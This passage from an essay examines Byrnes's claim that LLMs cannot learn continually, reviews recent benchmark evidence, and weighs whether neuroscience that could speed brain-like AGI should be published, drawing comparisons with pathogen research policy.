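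A reader made the limit more precise by noting that a transformer with 100 layers can carry out at most about 100 such updates in a row each time it produces a token. With written reasoning, 10,000 tokens would allow about a million. But only the tokens carry results from the last layer back to the first, and they hold far less information than a full set of changed parameters. The reader added that this is a weakness of transformers, not of imitation, and that a network with a better kind of memory might avoid it.

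The argument covers only models that learn by imitation and then stay frozen. Byrnes also believes that no further training could turn an LLM into a real continual learner, but he leaves that out of the argument.

### Is RLVR a way out?

RLVR changes a model's parameters based on the model's own successes, much as in the Breakout program. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) says that the major recent gains in ability came from developers using more computing power for reinforcement learning.

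In his reply, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes agrees that RLVR makes a huge practical difference. But he argues that a model gets at most a little information from learning whether a long answer was right, and much more from predicting every token of a text. By his rough estimate, RLVR could take half of the training compute and supply 0.01 percent of the information. He suspects that RLVR mainly teaches a model when to use strategies it has already learned from people, such as backtracking or questioning an assumption. In one study he cites, models without RLVR could usually solve the same problems as models with it, given up to about 1,000 tries. He warns that such studies are old and didn't use the best models.

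A team at Nvidia reported the opposite, that reinforcement learning can find solutions the original model would never reach. Byrnes replied with an example. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps, and training raises the chance of getting each step right from 10 to 95 percent. The chance of solving the whole problem is then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{before:} \quad & 0.1^{20} = 10^{-20} \\
\text{after:} \quad & 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36
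\end{aligned}
$$

The original model would never succeed in practice, so training has effectively given it a new ability. But the trained model takes no step that the original couldn't take, so it is fair to say that the steps come from the original.

Other readers suggested ways for an LLM to learn after its release. One was to keep a database of what it finds out. Another was to use a second network, like one Sakana AI has trained, that turns a document directly into a small set of changes to the LLM's parameters. Byrnes said neither is what he means by real continual learning. One reader complained that, on his definition, a system could fill its database with the contents of 1,000 unwritten textbooks and still not count as learning continually.

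Another reader cited experiments in which a frozen transformer, after training on records of other agents learning, seemed to keep learning on its own. Byrnes proposed ending the records before those agents had finished improving, then checking whether the transformer surpassed the best performance in them. The reader had thought one of the published graphs showed this, but conceded that it didn't.

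Cost may also be part of the explanation. One commenter pointed out that developers replace their models every couple of months. A company that let its copy learn on the job would need its own version of the model and have to start again at the next upgrade. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* adds that if a model learned from every user's feedback, bad actors could easily teach it to be racist. Developers have therefore had good reasons not to release models that keep learning, so the lack of such products is only weak evidence that nobody can build them.

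### The Riemann hypothesis falls

In 2025 Byrnes explained why nobody had found the simple core of intelligence he proposed, even though it would be worth so much money. He compared it to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which nobody had proved despite a $1 million prize. He wrote that companies might or might not have solved it if they had spent billions of dollars on it, and that the proof could still turn out to be elegant.

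The Riemann hypothesis remained unproven for another 17 months. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove it, but made progress on a related problem (Anthropic, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that this is more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof on 21 November using several checking programs.

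Byrnes can no longer use the example as he did, but his more general point still holds, because a discovery can take a very long time even when many people want it. The proof is a bigger problem for his comparison of LLMs with research tools such as Google, since a search engine doesn't supply the missing idea in a proof.

It is less clear whether LLMs can build whole new fields of thought. Earlier in 2026, Byrnes had argued that mathematicians could follow LLMs' results using concepts they already had, whereas people had spent 200 years creating the concepts of modern number theory. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. But nobody has yet explained the full proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will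 Change Everything*, writes that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". If mathematicians find new concepts in the full proof, that will further weaken Byrnes's argument.

### Longer tasks, unfamiliar games and a robot

Byrnes's own test for AGI is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human intervention. The closest measurements come from METR, which estimates how long a task, in skilled human time, a model can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.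 If founding a company and running it for five years takes one person 10,000 hours, the trend would get there in

$$3.6 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{10{,}000}{27}\right) \approx 31 \text{ months}$$

or around the middle of 2029. But METR's 27-hour tasks have answers that can be checked, and a founder may not know for a year whether a decision was right. The founder also learns from customers and mistakes all that time, while a frozen model can only take notes. If Byrnes is right about continual learning, the trend should bend somewhere between a day and five years. METR's figures don't show a bend yet.

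ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, according to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. These scores refute the common claim that LLMs can handle only what resembles their training data. They are weaker evidence about learning over years, because a model can probably keep everything it discovers about one of these games in its context window.

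Byrnes also wrote in 2025 that nobody would have to develop robotics software for a real AGI. A person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot within a few hours, and he expected an AGI to do the same. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This partly matches what Byrnes described, but he also expected rapid improvement with practice, which a success rate doesn't measure.

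### Who would find the new method?

Even if LLMs have a permanent weakness, that may not delay AGI much. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that AI companies concentrate on scaling because it still works, and that if it stopped working, they could all have their researchers look for a new method. Byrnes agrees that the need for a new method is no reason to relax, and says that planning would be urgent even if AGI were 25 years away. But he doubts that money and talent guarantee a quick discovery.

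The companies could also use LLMs in the search. In 2025, Byrnes expected LLMs to help only as other research tools do. He said it wouldn't matter much if he was wrong, because the dangerous period would begin once the new method existed, whether people or LLMs had found it. In June 2026, he still thought LLMs would always be worse than people at this kind of research, though he accepted that how much they can help affects when AGI arrives.

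His own account of LLMs gives a reason to doubt his first answer. He thinks they work best when they have plenty of human work to learn from and an automatic way to check results. Research on learning algorithms has a good deal of both, since there are many papers and anyone can run a new algorithm and measure how well it learns. Small tests can mislead, though, because many algorithms that do well on toy problems fail on larger ones.

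In June 2026, Byrnes repeated his range of 5 to 25 years and said he more or less assumes business as usual. If LLMs doubled the speed of the search from then on, the range would shrink to 2.5 to 12.5 years, or late 2028 to late 2038.

Recent forecasts of AI progress have more often been too slow than too fast. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September. These results are a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume business as usual. They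 don't show whether LLMs have a permanent weakness, because someone who believes they do could have predicted all of those scores correctly.

### An LLM with a brain-like part

The two kinds of AI may not stay separate. An LLM could, for example, keep changing its parameters while people use it. *Transformer* compares what LLMs lack to the hippocampus, which stores new experiences without overwriting old knowledge. Sutton, who puts LLMs at roughly a quarter of intelligence, says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that networks' tendency to forget old skills is "totally curable". If he is right, LLM developers could also use the cure.

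The first such system might learn badly. One of Alexander's readers imagined an agent that learns 100 times more slowly than a person. If a new employee needed to be shown a task 5 or 10 times, the agent would need to be shown it 500 or 1,000 times, so nobody would hire it for office work, even though it would be a continual learner.

Builders could also start with a brain-like learner and give it more imitation training than any human gets. Greenblatt suggests changing the brain's algorithm so that it can use 10²⁶ FLOP of imitation on the best available data. He expects this would make early versions useful sooner, and so make the takeoff smoother. It might also give the machine some of LLMs' decent behavior, at least for a while.

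Or LLMs might take over most work that people have documented and computers can check, as chess programs took over chess, and leave the rest to people until another kind of AI arrives. In that case, a brain-like AGI would appear in a world that already relied on LLMs, and its builders might well have used them to write its code.

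## Whether to publish neuroscience that could speed brain-like AGI

People trying to build a brain-like AGI and people trying to make one safe need many of the same papers. If a laboratory publishes a partial account of how the cortex learns, it can't control which group uses it. Safety researchers could use the account to predict how an AGI's desires would change with experience and to test reward functions on small versions of the real algorithm, but builders could also use it to finish the algorithm sooner.

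### What a machine wants and what it can do

Byrnes separates two questions about reward in the brain. One is how a reward changes what the animal does next, which depends on the learning algorithms of the cortex and striatum. The other is how the Steering Subsystem calculates the reward. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he argues that neuroscientists should understand the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex, ideally with a very long gap. If neuroscientists understood the cortex first, programmers would have an algorithm capable of AGI without knowing how to make it compassionate.

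He thinks neuroscience is heading for the opposite order. By his estimate, almost all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning regions. He also expects the cortex to be easier to understand, because it is fairly uniform, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of unrelated circuits. He would therefore like progress on the cortex to be slow. A delay might let another kind of AI arrive first, or change the political situation, but he thinks both possibilities matter less than having more time for safety research.

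The distinction has exceptions, because some drives make a learner more capable. DeepMind's Atari program scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game that requires a lot of exploration before the first reward. In 2018 OpenAI beat the average human score with a program that also got a reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. Byrnes includes curiosity among the few drives an AGI would need. He says a machine with curiosity alone might study the shapes of clouds forever, so he thinks it may also need a drive to pay attention to people.

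Byrnes considers these drives the easy part. Curiosity already has a large literature, and a program that detects human speech is trivial to write, so another paper on either would not help builders much. This is a good answer if a few simple drives are enough, but a weaker one if Adam Marblestone is right about the many specialized cost functions he describes in Asterisk, because research on steering could then explain much of human ability too.

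Some research on learning is also useful for safety. For example, Byrnes's theory of compassion needs a predictor that stops learning at certain moments. So the brain region a paper covers is only a rough guide to its risk. A better test is whether the finding would make a machine more capable if its goals stayed the same.

### What Byrnes publishes and withholds

Byrnes expects that the inventors of brain-like AGI will have a slot in their code labelled "reward function" and won't know what to put in it. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he says he hopes they will then find a literature full of clear explanations and workable ideas, which is why he publishes his work on social drives.

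Byrnes is more careful about the cortex. A reader of his early posts said they felt slightly nervous whenever a new one appeared. Byrnes replied that he had some ideas about the details of the cortical algorithm that he hadn't seen in print, and that he didn't plan to post or even pursue them. He had once sent a draft to a couple of people to check that it was safe to publish, and neither saw a problem. He said he would welcome a group of reviewers to give second opinions, but that it felt arrogant to worry that his free-time blog posts might advance the field.

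His practice relies heavily on his own judgement. In 2023 he wouldn't explain why he expected LLMs to fall short, but in 2026 he published part of his reasoning. His public account of how the brain's predictors learn might also slightly help someone trying to build brain-like AGI. Nobody else can tell whether the ideas he withholds are dangerous or just wrong, and he says he isn't sure they are correct or new.

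### The case for mapping the brain

Byrnes is enthusiastic about connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. He argues that a map of the cortex would mostly record what one animal has learned, like a list of a trained network's parameters, and would give only indirect evidence about the learning algorithm. A map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would show the innate circuits themselves. Researchers have traced few of these circuits in detail, except where they had a medical reason, as with hunger and obesity.

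Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They call the existing maps of small pieces of cortex "scientifically dazzling but strategically insufficient", because the maps omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Marblestone had commented on a draft of Byrnes's essay, so their agreement with him isn't entirely independent.

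Maps could also help with whole brain emulation, which appeals to Byrnes because a copy of a known person would have a fairly predictable character. He thinks anyone who understood the brain well enough to run an emulation could already build a brain-like AGI, and that somebody probably would. But if a complete map of a human brain existed by then, emulation might follow soon after. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues against emulation research, but allows that connectomics may be an exception if it doesn't try to reverse-engineer the brain's learning algorithm.

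That condition may be hard to meet, since the MICrONS map of mouse cortex has already given researchers a clue to how the cortex learns. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to turn maps into simulations and predictive models of neural circuits. Byrnes's argument therefore supports mapping the deep structures much more strongly than mapping more cortex.

The maps may also come too late. A software engineer who worked on Princeton's map of the fruit fly brain told Byrnes that expecting a map of a whole mouse brain in about a decade would be somewhat optimistic, and that primate brains might take a few decades. Byrnes replied that he had said only that faster progress was possible, and that a new method of labelling each neuron with its own molecular barcode might remove much of the need to correct the tracing by hand.

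### A hundred thousand papers

Neuroscience findings that are harmless today could later help people build brain-like AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers about how the brain works. A programmer can do little with a measurement of signals in one layer of the cortex while nobody knows what the layer is for. Once people roughly understood how the brain figures things out, they would know which measurements to look up, and he expects they would quickly add the brain's remaining tricks to an AI.

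If he is right, withholding one more paper of details would achieve little, because builders would still have the other 100,000. The paper that supplied the main principle would matter far more, since it would make all the others usable. But its authors might not recognize it, because every rival theory of the cortex looked like a promising principle to somebody. They would also have strong reasons to publish, since whoever explains how learning works can expect to become famous. In a 2025 podcast interview for The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Xaq Pitkow called the lack of such an explanation "the biggest gaping hole in neuroscience".

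The overhang could be smaller than it looks. The papers cover different species and use different methods, and some of their findings are surely wrong. Byrnes hasn't tested his claim that builders could combine the findings easily, and nobody can test it properly without the missing principle.

### Reasons to publish anyway

Secrecy could slow safety research more than it slows builders. A small group can build a machine in private, but a safety plan needs criticism from people outside the group that wrote it. Byrnes himself points out that keeping the method secret would rule out public risk evaluations and widespread alignment research. Tan, a safety researcher writing in May 2026, suspects that AI companies already have many alignment findings they can't publish because they are too closely tied to secret training methods. This is a guess, but safety findings do become harder to share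 when they reveal how a system is trained.

*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* gives a different reason to worry less about openness. It predicts that more investment in language models now will significantly slow their progress later. That could be true of a technology that improves steadily as companies spend more on it, but it would not apply to a discovery that a small group could exploit with ten chips.

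Brain research also helps patients. Jain and Lichtman hope that wiring maps will reveal "fingerprints" of neurological and psychiatric diseases. A broad restriction on publication would harm people who are ill now to reduce a risk that depends on several uncertain forecasts. I would need much better evidence for those forecasts to think the restriction justified.

 Leaving out a piece of code that has no medical use would cost patients much less.

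A single paper also rarely changes much. Byrnes says he contributes "epsilon", a mathematician's word for a tiny amount, to reverse-engineering the cortex, compared with people who have worked on it full-time for decades. Most authors could say the same. But one paper usually contributes very little to safety too, so authors still have to compare the two effects.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that researchers report any improvement in safety alongside "capabilities externalities", its term for the ways safety work can hasten AI's risks by making systems more capable. In their roadmap, Mineault and colleagues favour projects that improve safety without drastically increasing capability, and acknowledge that some ways of copying neural systems could increase risk. *NeuroAI and Beyond* recommends that researchers establish norms and safeguards now, while the field is small.

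### Neural democratisation

Publication also affects how many people can build advanced AI. Bain and McCay (2023) note in *The neural democratisation of AI* that only a few companies can afford to train the best models. They argue that if scientists learned how the brain organizes neurons to produce thought with so little data and energy, smaller companies might be able to build powerful AI cheaply.

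Bain and McCay expect much of the necessary data to come from neurotechnology, such as devices that let people control machines with their brain activity. Companies already use such technology in gaming, wellness and workplace safety. A publication rule for journals wouldn't cover data that these companies keep and analyse themselves.

Bain and McCay raise several doubts about their own idea. The brain's advantage might come mainly from its size, more realistic artificial neurons haven't yet worked better, and large companies could buy successful rivals. They also expect mixed effects on regulation, because governments would have many more developers to watch, but no small group of large companies could lobby so effectively against the rules. McCay (2026) has since asked whether the risks from extra developers would outweigh any safety gains from brain-inspired AI. In Byrnes's scenario, with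 tens of thousands of possible builders, the loss of oversight seems much more important than the weaker lobbying.

### What happened with dangerous pathogens

Biologists have argued for longer about whether to publish hazardous findings. By 2011 two groups had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details, but changed its mind after the groups revised their papers, and the journals published both in 2012. In 2018 Canadian researchers published their synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in one journal after two others had rejected the paper, which shows that one journal's caution achieves little if another accepts the work.

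The US government has relied more on controlling funding. In 2014 it paused funding for some experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review. That review covered only a handful of projects in its first five years. In late July 2026 the government prohibited federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities (WBAP's *Trump Locks In Federal Funding Ban On Dangerous Gain-Of-Function Research* (2026)).

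*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research bans seven kinds of work, including experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or evade the immune system. An independent board will review borderline projects, and violators can lose their federal funding and face a five-year ban on new life-science grants. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

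The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall said it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Martonicz (2026) reports in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* that other experts warn it could leave countries less prepared for outbreaks.

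Nobody can count the accidents that any of these rules prevented. The rules have worked badly as filters on publication, and it is too early to judge the new ban. Neuroscience would be harder to regulate, because reviewers can ask whether an experiment makes a virus spread more easily but have no similar test for a theory of learning. Without a new law, the US policy doesn't cover privately funded work, so a copy of it for neuroscience would miss Astera's programme. The requirement that researchers assess the risks before they apply for money is worth borrowing.

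### One paper with three results

Suppose a neuroscientist studies mice that tend their injured cagemates, and her draft paper contains three results. She tries adding each one to a standard reinforcement-learning agent:

| Result | Effect on the agent's ability | Use for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring of a hypothalamic circuit that starts the tending | None | A possible model for a caring drive |
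| The same circuit makes young mice watch other mice | Learns slightly faster from demonstrations | Shows how a machine might come to notice people |
| Code for a learning rule fitted to recordings from the cortex | Needs half as much practice | Helps predict how the drive changes with experience |

She can then ask some questions about the third result, which is the worrying one:

- **Does the rest of the paper need it?** Other laboratories can check the circuit without the code, so she can leave the code out.
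- **How soon will somebody else publish it?** If a rival is six months behind, withholding it delays builders by six months at most, and by less if they are stuck on something else.
- **Who would lose by the delay?** The circuit may help doctors who study social disorders, but the code has no medical use yet. A few safety researchers could see it privately, though each extra copy makes a leak more likely.
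- **Can she reverse the decision?** She can release the code next year, but she can't take it back after releasing it.
- **Who else should judge?** She wants credit for the discovery, so she should ask somebody who understands AI and has no stake in the paper.

Given these answers, she would publish the two circuit results and hold back the code. The second result raises ability a little, but programmers can already make an agent pay attention to people. Her test isn't conclusive, because a rule that doesn't help a small agent might help a large one.

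Holding back the code also creates problems. The student who wrote it may need the publication to get a job, a co-author may disagree, and her funder may require her to share everything. She would have more choices if she considered these problems before she started recording from the cortex.
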